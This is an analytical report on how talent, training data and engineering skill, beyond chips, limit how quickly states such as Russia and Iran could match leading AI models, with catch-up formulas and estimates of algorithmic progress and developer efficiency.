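# Talent, data and engineering know-how as limits beyond compute on state AI programs

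## What a state needs besides chips to build and run a large AI model

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large collections of text and can then answer questions, write computer code and carry out tasks with software tools. Building one takes many specialised chips, so analysts who estimate when a lagging country could match today's leading models usually start with the chips it owns or can rent. The country also needs trained people, suitable text and engineering know-how, which it does not get by acquiring chips. These other needs matter most for countries such as Russia and Iran, which want their own models, face sanctions on advanced chips and have lost skilled workers to emigration.

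Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. A follower's lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a leading model and when it appears in the follower's own model.

### How developers make a model

Most developers keep much of their method secret. The K2 Team (2026) at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi is an exception. *K2-Horizon* documents six models from the first data to the final tests, and the team released the data, code and training logs with the models.

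A state first needs a large amount of text. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, each usually a word or part of one, in its first stage of training. For GigaChat, a family of Russian models, the GigaChat team took public web archives from 2017 to 2023, used a small classifier to pick out the languages it wanted, and used other models to select pages with educational value (*GigaChat Family*, 2025). It also ran character recognition on scanned books and articles, and built more than a hundred candidate tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, before choosing one that suits both Cyrillic words and code. This work takes programmers and people who know the language. Some of the text can be synthetic data, meaning text written by models. The K2 Team's pipelines produced about 10 trillion tokens of it.

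Some training text is available for free. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text with its open model, described in *Olmo 3* (2025). Selecting the right text is harder than collecting it. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of training its small model SmolLM3, ranks data selection above every other influence on the result. For example, scientific papers can make a small model worse because their style is so far from ordinary prose, even though they seem like ideal training text.

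Developers don't want to repeat the main training run, so they settle most decisions beforehand with small trial runs called ablations. Hugging Face's engineers ran more than 100. A typical one trained a model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 45 billion tokens, which took a day and a half on eight chips. The K2 Team used small models to work out how strongly each training step should adjust the parameters as models grow. Because of further trials, it halved the amount of text per step it had planned for its largest model. Researchers have to judge which results will still hold at full size. In Hugging Face's experience, developers can safely rule out a change for a large model if it hurts a small one, but they need to test helpful changes for longer.

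The next step is pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token of a text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the right token more likely. The largest K2-Horizon model went through 450,000 such steps, each covering about 34 million tokens. One chip cannot hold a model of this size, so systems engineers divide it among many machines and try to keep the chips from waiting for one another. They also keep the run from failing. The K2 Team had a program check the prediction error every half hour and return the run to a saved copy when the error jumped. The run went back further than the latest copy 40 times, and when the problem persisted, an engineer decided how far.

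After pretraining, many developers now add mid-training, a shorter stage on more specialised data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. The K2 Team used mid-training to teach its models to handle long documents, reason and use tools.

Post-training makes a text-predicting model usable by teaching it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Developers have the model imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning), show it pairs of better and worse answers, or let it attempt tasks and reinforce what succeeds (reinforcement learning). Reinforcement learning requires environments in which the model can practise. For its largest model, the K2 Team built environments such as sandboxes, search engines and simulated users, trained five specialised versions and merged them. The GigaChat team relied on professional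 "AI trainers", who wrote dialogues and graded answers; post-training of one of its open models used about 250,000 items. A state can pay for this work, but the people who do it must be fluent in the language and competent in the subject.

Developers need to test a model at every stage, and a state that wants a model in its own language needs tests in that language. Russian developers have a test set called MERA. In Iran, Amirkabir University and the developer Part AI announced a Persian test set with more than 40,000 samples in 2024, according to Recorded Future's *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025).

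Serving the finished model to users is a separate engineering job that continues as long as the service runs. The parameters of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes, and each chip in the K2 Team's cluster holds 141, so one copy needs at least six chips unless engineers compress it. The team released compressed versions. It also released an add-on that lets some of its smaller models generate text up to 2.2 times faster.

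The credits of the two projects give a rough idea of where the people go.

| Stage | People credited in *K2-Horizon* (core contributors) | People credited in *GigaChat Family* |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | 11 | 5 |
| Pre-training and its infrastructure | 13 | 3 |
| Post-training data | 30 | 15 |
| Post-training | 17 | 6 |
| Testing | 20 | 4 |
| Serving | 12 | none listed |

Neither list is a staff count, since many names recur from row to row and the GigaChat team thanks its infrastructure teams without listing them. Still, the numbers are small, and post-training data takes the most people. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now pre-train a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. If so, how many computer science graduates a country has matters less than whether it can keep a few dozen people who have done this before. Hugging Face also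 calls the work a "learning-by-doing discipline", in which a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that does so every year. This kind of skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice or from one another and which nobody has fully written down.

### How analysts estimate training compute

Developers often do not disclose how much compute a model took. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a research group that tracks AI development, gives the usual rule for working it out:

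training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 has a simple origin. For every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters costs twice as much again, which adds 4. The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. The largest K2-Horizon model is of this type. It has about 376 billion parameters and sends each token through 23.6 billion of them, so its pre-training took

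6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Dividing this by the speed of the chips gives the training time. An Nvidia H800 chip can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and Epoch AI estimates that large training runs achieve 30–50% of the theoretical speed in practice. At 40%, a thousand such chips would finish the run in about two months. If less experienced engineers achieved only 20% on the same chips, the run would take about four months.

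Those two months cover only a single successful run, and developers also need a lot of compute for other work, such as trial runs and debugging. For SmolLM3, trial runs and debugging used 161,280 chip-hours, adding 58% to the main run's 276,480. Larger companies spend far more on exploration. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs of released models accounted for about 10% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax.

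### Three tasks that need different skills

How much a state lacks depends on its goal. Training a frontier model is largely a search for unpublished methods. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, mostly on experiments, synthetic data and other research. OpenAI's commitments for all uses of compute in 2026 total about $50 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. At this level, researchers who can tell which ideas deserve a large experiment are scarce.

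A developer behind the frontier can start from designs that others have tested. The K2 Team based the shape of three of its networks on Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and took its first target for the amount of text per training step from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Borrowing like this lets followers benefit from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reduce the compute needed for a given performance. They still need strong engineers and data specialists, but fewer people who can invent new methods.

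MiniMax and Z.ai each put well under half of their compute into final training runs, which suggests that followers still need to run experiments of their own. Denain and Wu call this evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide error margins. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reaches a similar view from other cases. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes using several times less training compute, but the essay describes copying as unlikely to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Followers can skip some experiments by using published methods, but their own staff still have to make those methods work.

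Adapting an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is a much smaller job. The developer continues the training on text in the local language and then repeats some post-training. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a case that started with Gemma 3-4B, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters, and trained it on another 50 billion tokens of Arabic and English. By the rule above, that took about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the K2-Horizon figure. Eight H800-type chips could do it in under five days. Hugging Face advises most organisations to try this route before considering training from scratch. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a related shortcut. Both routes leave the state dependent on models that others choose to release or sell access to.

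### The Russian and Iranian programs

Russia's best-documented developer is Sber, the country's largest bank, in which the state holds a controlling stake. Its Moscow technology company, SaluteDevices, makes GigaChat. The team trained the open GigaChat base model from scratch with less than 2 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule above, under a tenth of the K2-Horizon figure. The company has not disclosed these details for its larger commercial models. Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, makes the YandexGPT models, and the GigaChat team complains that Yandex reveals little about how it trains them. Russia therefore has teams that have trained models behind the frontier, as well as groups that adapt foreign open-weight models, including Qwen.

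In 2021 Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei called for Iran to become one of the ten leading countries in AI, and the government opened a National AI Organization in July 2024. In March 2025 Vice President Hossein Afshin presented a national AI platform that more than 100 professors and researchers had worked on with Sharif University of Technology, and scheduled its public release for about March 2026. A Sharif representative said the platform used an open-source framework and would keep working if Iran were cut off from the internet. Recorded Future, the security company that compiled this history, found several Iranian firms with chatbots but could not tell whether they had trained their own models or were running open-source ones. Part AI has adapted Meta's Llama 3.1 to Persian and published the resulting versions. The official roadmap relies on training 600,000 AI experts by the Persian year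 that begins in March 2031. PressTV's *Pezeshkian urges practical deployment of AI to boost productivity* (2026), a state media report of 2 December, describes President Masoud Pezeshkian as emphasizing a more modest goal, practical uses that raise productivity.

The pace of these programs matters to other countries because of how governments use the results. Recorded Future finds that Iran has used AI in cyberattacks, influence operations, military and intelligence systems and the repression of its own citizens, though the military uses remain unproven in operation. A foreign AI company can close the account of a hacker it detects, but it can't cut off access to a model that runs on a government's own machines, so the hacker is limited by how good that model is. Allies may also share their progress. Russia and Iran signed a twenty-year partnership in January 2025 that Iran's foreign ministry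 says covers AI, and in July 2026 Iran became a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, as PressTV's *Iran joins founding states of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports.

Governments that restrict chip exports are trying to delay other states' AI programs, and to estimate the delay they need to know what else limits those programs. They usually rely on a compute-based forecast, which estimates when a developer will reach a capability from the compute it has and the compute the capability requires. But if Russia or Iran obtained the chips tomorrow, it would still need time to gather people and text before its first good training run. Any further delay would depend on developer efficiency, the performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute compared with others at the same date. A team that needs three times the compute for the same result is behind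 even when its chips match everyone else's.

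## How compute-based forecasts predict catch-up

Training a model of a given quality takes less compute every year, so a lagging state can eventually match one of today's models even if it gets no more chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out what this means for leaders and followers. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that classified photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5. They describe the link between money and results in two steps:

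b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b)

Here i is the money a developer invests, b is the compute that money buys, and p is the performance of the finished model, for example how well it predicts text. The function f_h improves as chips deliver more computation per dollar, and f_a improves as training methods get better. These improvements lower the cost of reaching a given performance (the access effect) and raise the performance that a given investment buys (the performance effect).

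Suppose three developers have a large, a medium and a very small budget. The one with the large budget reaches a new capability first. The second gets there later, and eventually the third does too. By then the leader has gone further, because the improvements that helped the others reach that capability also helped the leader. Followers match the leader only if performance hits a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer improves them much.

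*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that developers will have released between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. They project the world's total AI compute, calculate the share used for training, and divide that share among models of different sizes, without accounting for the supply of engineers.

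### How fast the required compute falls

Many forecasts assume that required compute falls threefold each year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated this rate in 2024 for pre-training alone. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviewed newer estimates and now guesses about tenfold a year with post-training included, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

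The 60-fold figure comes from models released between 2023 and 2025. The method is to pick a score on an index of benchmarks, find the smallest training run that had reached it by each date, and fit a line to the decline. Repeating this for several scores and taking a weighted average gives a decline of nearly 60-fold a year. The median is only 16-fold, because a few very steep lines pull up the average.

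Each line is based on so few models that the results can be absurd. Epoch AI notes one line that implies a 30,000-fold fall in required compute in a year. GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month after its release, with about a fifth of the compute. At that pace, required compute would fall more than 200 million-fold in a year. More likely, xAI had used far more compute than it needed.

Even so, the threefold figure is probably too low for catch-up, because it leaves out post-training and distillation. A follower trying to reproduce something that already exists with as little compute as possible can use both, and distillation lets it learn from the leader's own model.

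Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later paper by Ho and colleagues, estimates growth of sixfold a year with its main statistical model and 20-fold with an alternative regression. Comparing individual AI models directly gives about tenfold, but single comparisons range from twofold to 400-fold. One of Ho's statistical models assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, and the economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could have overstated the growth rate by up to nine times. The assumption is awkward for forecasts about lagging states because the forecaster needs to know how developers differ.

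Epoch AI points out that compute counts also often omit the compute used to produce synthetic data, which for Microsoft's phi-4 came to about a quarter of the pre-training budget. A developer that trains on another company's outputs therefore looks more efficient than it is.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of algorithmic progress, all roughly three- to fourfold a year. They measure different things, so their agreement is less reassuring than some analysts think. One covers pre-training, and another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The third comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price of running models at a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware.

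The past rate may not hold either. OpenAI has published the pre-training loss of its models since GPT-3.5, a measure of how badly they predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This does not necessarily mean that methods are improving seven times faster. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research and a larger compute budget at once. Pre-training loss also does not reflect the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes.

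Followers do not automatically benefit from gains in training efficiency. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the startup Magic, reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOP, but a state that lacks Magic's methods does not get that reduction.

### The catch-up formula

Let R be the compute that a capability requires at the start and B the compute a state can put into one training run. If R falls g-fold a year and B grows h-fold, then after t years the state needs R/gᵗ and has B × hᵗ. It catches up when the two are equal, which happens after

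t = ln(R/B) / ln(gh) years.

Suppose the required compute R is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Kumar and Manning give for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the state's budget B is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat more than the largest K2-Horizon model used. The state is then short by a factor of 13. If required compute falls threefold a year and the budget stays flat, the state catches up in 2.4 years. If the budget also doubles every year, it catches up in 1.4 years. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so on these assumptions even a state with a flat budget would have caught up with it in 2026.

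A budget that stays flat in dollars buys more FLOP each year because chips improve. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the gain in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023. At that rate (h = 1.49), the wait would be 1.7 years. A state under sanctions that pays smugglers' prices or cannot buy the newest chips would get a smaller gain.

So far the calculation treats every developer as equally good. If a state's engineers need k times as much compute as others for the same result, the requirement becomes k × R, and the wait grows by ln(k)/ln(gh) years. A team that needs five times the compute waits 1.5 years longer with a flat budget and 0.9 years longer with a budget that doubles each year. The extra wait does not depend on how many chips the state has at the start.

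| Yearly fall in required compute (g) | Wait, flat budget | Wait, doubling budget | Extra wait if k = 5, flat budget | Extra wait if k = 5, doubling budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |
| 3-fold | 2.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1.1 years | 0.9 years | 0.7 years | 0.5 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 0.5 years | 0.4 years | 0.3 years |

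The uncertainty about g matters at least as much as a fivefold difference in skill. With a flat budget and a tenfold yearly fall, a developer with k = 5 catches up in 1.8 years, sooner than a fully efficient developer with a threefold fall. A high g also shortens the delay caused by poor engineering, as long as the team obtains the new methods.

A state can catch up with GPT-4o and still fall further behind the frontier. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If a state's compute budget only doubles each year, the ratio of the leaders' compute to the state's grows 2.5-fold annually. With g = 3 and equal access to methods, the state's lag would then lengthen by about four months every year.

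The formula can be far off, as it was for DeepSeek-R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, within months on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. With g = 3 and a flat budget, a tenfold gap should take 2.1 years to close. For it to close in half a year, either required compute would have to fall a hundredfold a year or DeepSeek would have to need only a sixth of the compute that others did. Reasoning training was a single breakthrough that gave an unusually large boost for little compute, which is hard to predict from an average rate. DeepSeek may also have trained on OpenAI's outputs.

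### Assumptions behind the short waits

Pilz and colleagues first assume that all developers get better methods at the same time, then explain why this is unrealistic. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues argue that new methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. That favours places these employees move to, and for the most part they do not move to Russia or Iran.

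The formula can include such a delay. A state that gets each method d years late needs gᵈ times as much compute as a developer with current methods. With a flat budget, the delay adds exactly d years to the wait. With g = 3 and a budget that doubles each year, a one-year delay adds about seven months.

Outsiders sometimes rebuild secret methods quickly. Epoch AI describes how a small academic team used limited public information to build RoseTTAFold, an imitation of Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2, within seven months. The copy scored 80% on a standard measure, against 90% for the original. But even a team that learned a method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leaders would keep working in the meantime.

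Using a single value of g for everyone also assumes that better methods save the same share of compute in small training runs as in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes that help large runs more. If a state has a small budget, the compute it needs may therefore fall more slowly than it did for the leaders.

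Pilz and colleagues also warn that a lot of compute does not guarantee a powerful model, because large training runs need talented researchers. The formula has no term for hiring them. Finding people who have done the work before and are willing to come is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. At $350,000 each, thirty researchers would cost about $10 million a year, which is small next to the compute bill of a serious program.

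Finally, the formula compares one training run with another, so B should be the compute available for the final run. Forecasters often know only how many chips a state has in total. Denain and Wu show how large the difference can be by comparing the research and development compute spending that MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they went public in January 2026 with the cost of training the models each company released. To estimate the training cost, they converted FLOP into chip-hours, assuming that pre-training uses 15–35% of the chips' theoretical speed, and priced each chip-hour at $1.50 to $3.00.

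| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

A forecaster who assumes that all of a state's chips are available for the final run therefore underestimates the wait. In the example with a threefold fall and a flat budget, using MiniMax's share adds 1.4 years and using Z.ai's adds 1.9. Either adds about as much time as a fivefold gap in developer efficiency.

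Followers could avoid this delay if borrowed methods let them skip most of the experiments. Final training runs should then make up a much larger share of their spending than of OpenAI's. MiniMax partly fits that prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

Even MiniMax's higher share depends largely on the uncertain cost of training its video model Hailuo 02, which was somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the company's share to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the experiments for those models. The data cover only one period from each of three companies, which is too little to separate the effect of being behind from differences in products and strategy.

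Russia and Iran may also differ from all three companies. A state that wants to match a two-year-old model will find more of the answers already published than Z.ai did near the frontier. But an inexperienced team may waste more runs.

### Whether researchers and compute can replace each other

A state short of researchers might try to compensate with more chips, running many experiments where a better team would need only a few well-chosen ones. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits progress.

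Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research. Their question was whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips, but the answer also bears on states that have chips and lack people. They write research effort F as a function of research compute K and labour L:

F = (γKʳ + (1 − γ)Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

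The weight γ sets how much compute counts relative to labour. If companies choose the cheapest mix of the two, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute raises their compute per employee by σ%. This lets the economists infer σ from staff numbers, wages and chip rental prices, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. The second estimate counts experiments at close to frontier size instead of raw compute, assuming that researchers learn little from small experiments as models grow. It is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution. The results differ because compute has become much cheaper relative to wages, while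 an experiment the size of a frontier model has become more expensive.

The data are not good enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But Denain and Wu (the same Cheryl Wu) later found that OpenAI spent about nine times as much outside the final runs as on them that year. A constant error in the ratio would drop out of the calculation, but a ratio that shifted over the years would change the estimates. The second estimate would be affected most, because a fixed ratio implies that each company could always run the same number of frontier-size experiments. The first estimate also depends on how chip prices are calculated, and a different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, moving it from the range for substitutes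 to the range for complements.

Later work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treat a shortage of compute for experiments as a possible limit on research, citing Whitfill and Wu.

If the first estimate is right, a lagging state such as Iran could make up for missing researchers by acquiring more chips, but if the second is right, the extra chips would do little until it had people who could use them. Neither estimate covers a state program, and the headcounts behind them don't distinguish researchers who have trained a frontier model from other employees.

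## Measuring developer skill against compute

The catch-up formula includes a term, k, for the extra compute a less skilled team needs to get the same result. Researchers can estimate k by comparing the test scores of models from many developers, adjusted for the compute each model took. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The "secret sauce" is whatever lets one company get more out of the same compute than another, such as cleaner data, a stronger model to learn from or better engineers.

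### A regression on 809 models

Most of the scores come from a leaderboard that Hugging Face ran for open-weight models until March 2025. The test is MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Mertens and colleagues collected each model's parameter and token counts, estimated its compute with the same rule of six that Epoch AI uses, and fitted this equation:

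ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

In this equation, y is the share of questions a model gets right, corrected for lucky guesses, and c is its training compute. δ depends only on the release period, so it captures improvements that reached the whole field. ν depends only on the developer, and ε is what remains for the individual model. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which accounts for the ceiling at 100% by counting a rise from 90% to 93% about as much as one from 50% to 60%.

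The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would lift a model from 50% to 69%. Dividing a developer's ν by β converts its advantage into an equivalent amount of compute:

compute factor = 10^(ν/β)

Google's ν is 0.63, so a typical small developer would need about six times Google's compute to match its score. "Small" refers to the average compute a developer's models use, not the size of its staff.

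By this measure, ten large developers use compute between 2.3 and 61 times as efficiently as small ones. Progress shared by the whole field raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between the first period (up to September 2023) and the last (from July 2024). That is a little over threefold a year, close to the rate assumed in many forecasts, but the agreement may be luck. The coefficient for the middle period is already as high as the one for the last, so the regression shows no shared progress between those two periods.

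Models from the same developer also differ widely in compute efficiency. After allowing for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Some of these models specialise in tasks that MMLU-Pro does not test, and some training runs turn out better than others. A single good or bad release is therefore weak evidence of a team's skill.

### Compute at the frontier, skill below it

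Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, the developer explains about 14%, and nearly half remains unexplained. Mertens and colleagues also conclude that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but that figure comes from a different calculation. They took the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and divided each model's score among the terms of the equation. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

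Compute dominates this comparison because it grew so much. By the paper's figures, GPT-4.5 took about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. The largest compute factor for any developer's skill is 61, far too small to offset that gap.

Developers have reached similar scores with very different amounts of compute. Google's Flan UL2 scored 17% with 10^23.1 FLOP. Later, Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored 18% with 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute. Progress shared across developers and Nvidia's own advantage contributed about equally to the reduction. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers' models, the compute needed for such a score fell about 8,000-fold.

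A company that wants to lead has to buy more compute than its rivals, but a follower aiming at a fixed target can reach it much sooner if its engineers are good. Russia and Iran would be followers if they tried to match one of today's models, so a forecast of how soon they could do it should account for engineering skill, even though compute matters most at the frontier.

The 80–90% figure is also less reliable than it looks. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. In a second analysis that excludes such estimates, the best late model is DeepSeek-V3, at 10^25.8 FLOP. Compute remains the largest contributor, but the published contributions do not add up to the published total.

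The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 is probably too high. It matches a count of all 671 billion parameters in this mixture-of-experts model, of which only 37 billion are active. Counting active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only four times as much as Llama 2 70B. With β at 0.79, four times the compute would explain about a quarter of the improvement from 30% to 73%, and better methods and data would have to explain the rest. Correcting this properly would require rerunning the regression with active parameters throughout. Until then, it is hard to say how much of open-weight models' progress came from compute.

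### From efficiency to years of delay

The table uses each compute factor as k in the catch-up formula, and g is again the yearly fall in required compute. The table applies to a state whose engineers are as efficient as the average small developer in the sample. The factors follow from Mertens and colleagues' published coefficients.

| Developer the state is compared with | Compute factor | Extra wait, g = 3, flat budget | Extra wait, g = 3, doubling budget | Extra wait, g = 10, flat budget |
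|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.8 years | 0.5 years | 0.4 years |
| Meta | 4.8 | 1.4 years | 0.9 years | 0.7 years |
| Google | 6.2 | 1.7 years | 1.0 years | 0.8 years |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7.0 | 1.8 years | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Anthropic | 8.7 | 2.0 years | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| OpenAI | 10.5 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 years |
| xAI | 13.4 | 2.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |
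| 01.AI | 22.8 | 2.8 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 3.7 years | 2.3 years | 1.8 years |
| Nvidia | 61 | 3.7 years | 2.3 years | 1.8 years |

At g = 3, the extra wait is between 0.8 and 3.7 years, depending on whose model the state wants to match. For example, a forecaster who starts from the compute of an OpenAI model would use the OpenAI row, which adds about two years. The Microsoft and Nvidia rows apply only to models those companies trained themselves. For the developers from Meta to xAI in the table, the extra wait is 1.4 to 2.4 years at g = 3, and about a year or less at Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold yearly fall.

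These figures already include the effect of learning about new methods late. A team that works with two-year-old methods needs more compute than its rivals, which shows up in the regression as a low ν. Adding a separate delay for the slow spread of methods would count this handicap twice.

The table also assumes that the state's engineers never improve relative to the others. In the earlier example, the state's budget is 13 times too small. If its team starts with k = 10, g = 3 and the budget stays flat, the state waits 4.5 years, 2.1 of them because of the team's inefficiency. If the team halves its handicap every year, the wait falls to 2.7 years, with only 0.4 due to inefficiency. A team's rate of improvement can therefore matter more than its initial skill.

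### Why the range is only a rough bound

The range from 0.8 to 3.7 years covers central estimates, some of which are very uncertain. The regression cannot reliably distinguish DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI from small developers. For OpenAI, a standard 95% interval around ν runs from 0.2 to about 550 times a small developer's efficiency. DeepSeek's low factor may also be partly an error, because the inflated compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 makes the company look less efficient than it was.

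The highest factors probably reflect more than skill. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on synthetic data, and Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left on the larger model's outputs. Such help can save a lot of compute, but compute counts usually omit it. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. A state with access to a good teacher model could get some of this advantage without Microsoft's or Nvidia's engineers.

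On the other hand, the table could understate the handicap of a state that trains from scratch, because many of the models are adaptations of others. Of the leaderboard's entries, 770 are built on 211 base models, and Mertens and colleagues assigned each adapted model the token count of its base. If a small developer adapted Llama, its score depends heavily on Meta's pre-training, which a state training from scratch would not have.

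The results also depend on the test. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, shared progress was worth a factor of 11 instead of 7.5, and the gap between a developer's efficient and inefficient models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers trained specifically for mathematics, which would make them look more efficient on this test than they are at other work.

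A regression of this kind cannot establish that skill caused the differences. Companies did not receive their compute at random, since a team with a good record can more easily raise money for chips. The equation also gives each developer one fixed level of efficiency for two and a half years. The developer estimates hardly changed when the equation treated time differently, for example with a separate effect for each quarter, but this does not solve either problem.

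Finally, the data end in March 2025, about a year before the start of the acceleration in OpenAI's pre-training that Cotra and Denain measured. If that acceleration came from methods OpenAI has kept secret, the company's advantage over small developers may now be larger than 10.5. The data also exclude reasoning models, because nobody had good figures for the compute those models use while answering.

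### Gains that appear only at large scale

Like the catch-up formula, the regression assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally. When Mertens and colleagues split the large developers' models into a low-compute half and a high-compute half, the coefficients implied that shared progress was worth a factor of 1.7 in the low half and about 50 in the high half. Both numbers are imprecise, but experiments also suggest that better methods help large runs more.

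Anson Ho's 2024 study, the source of the threefold rate, implies that training methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a modern language model with only 3.6 million parameters and ran ablations, replacing one component at a time with an older or alternative version. They measured how much compute each modified model needed to reach the same prediction error.

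Most components made little difference. Moving normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, earlier in each layer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.9. A newer way of adjusting the parameters reduced it by 1.7, and a better way of encoding word order by 1.4. Together, all the tested changes since 2012 reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7. The improvements overlap, so a team that has missed several of them is less far behind than their individual gains would suggest. Published estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs bring the total to 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

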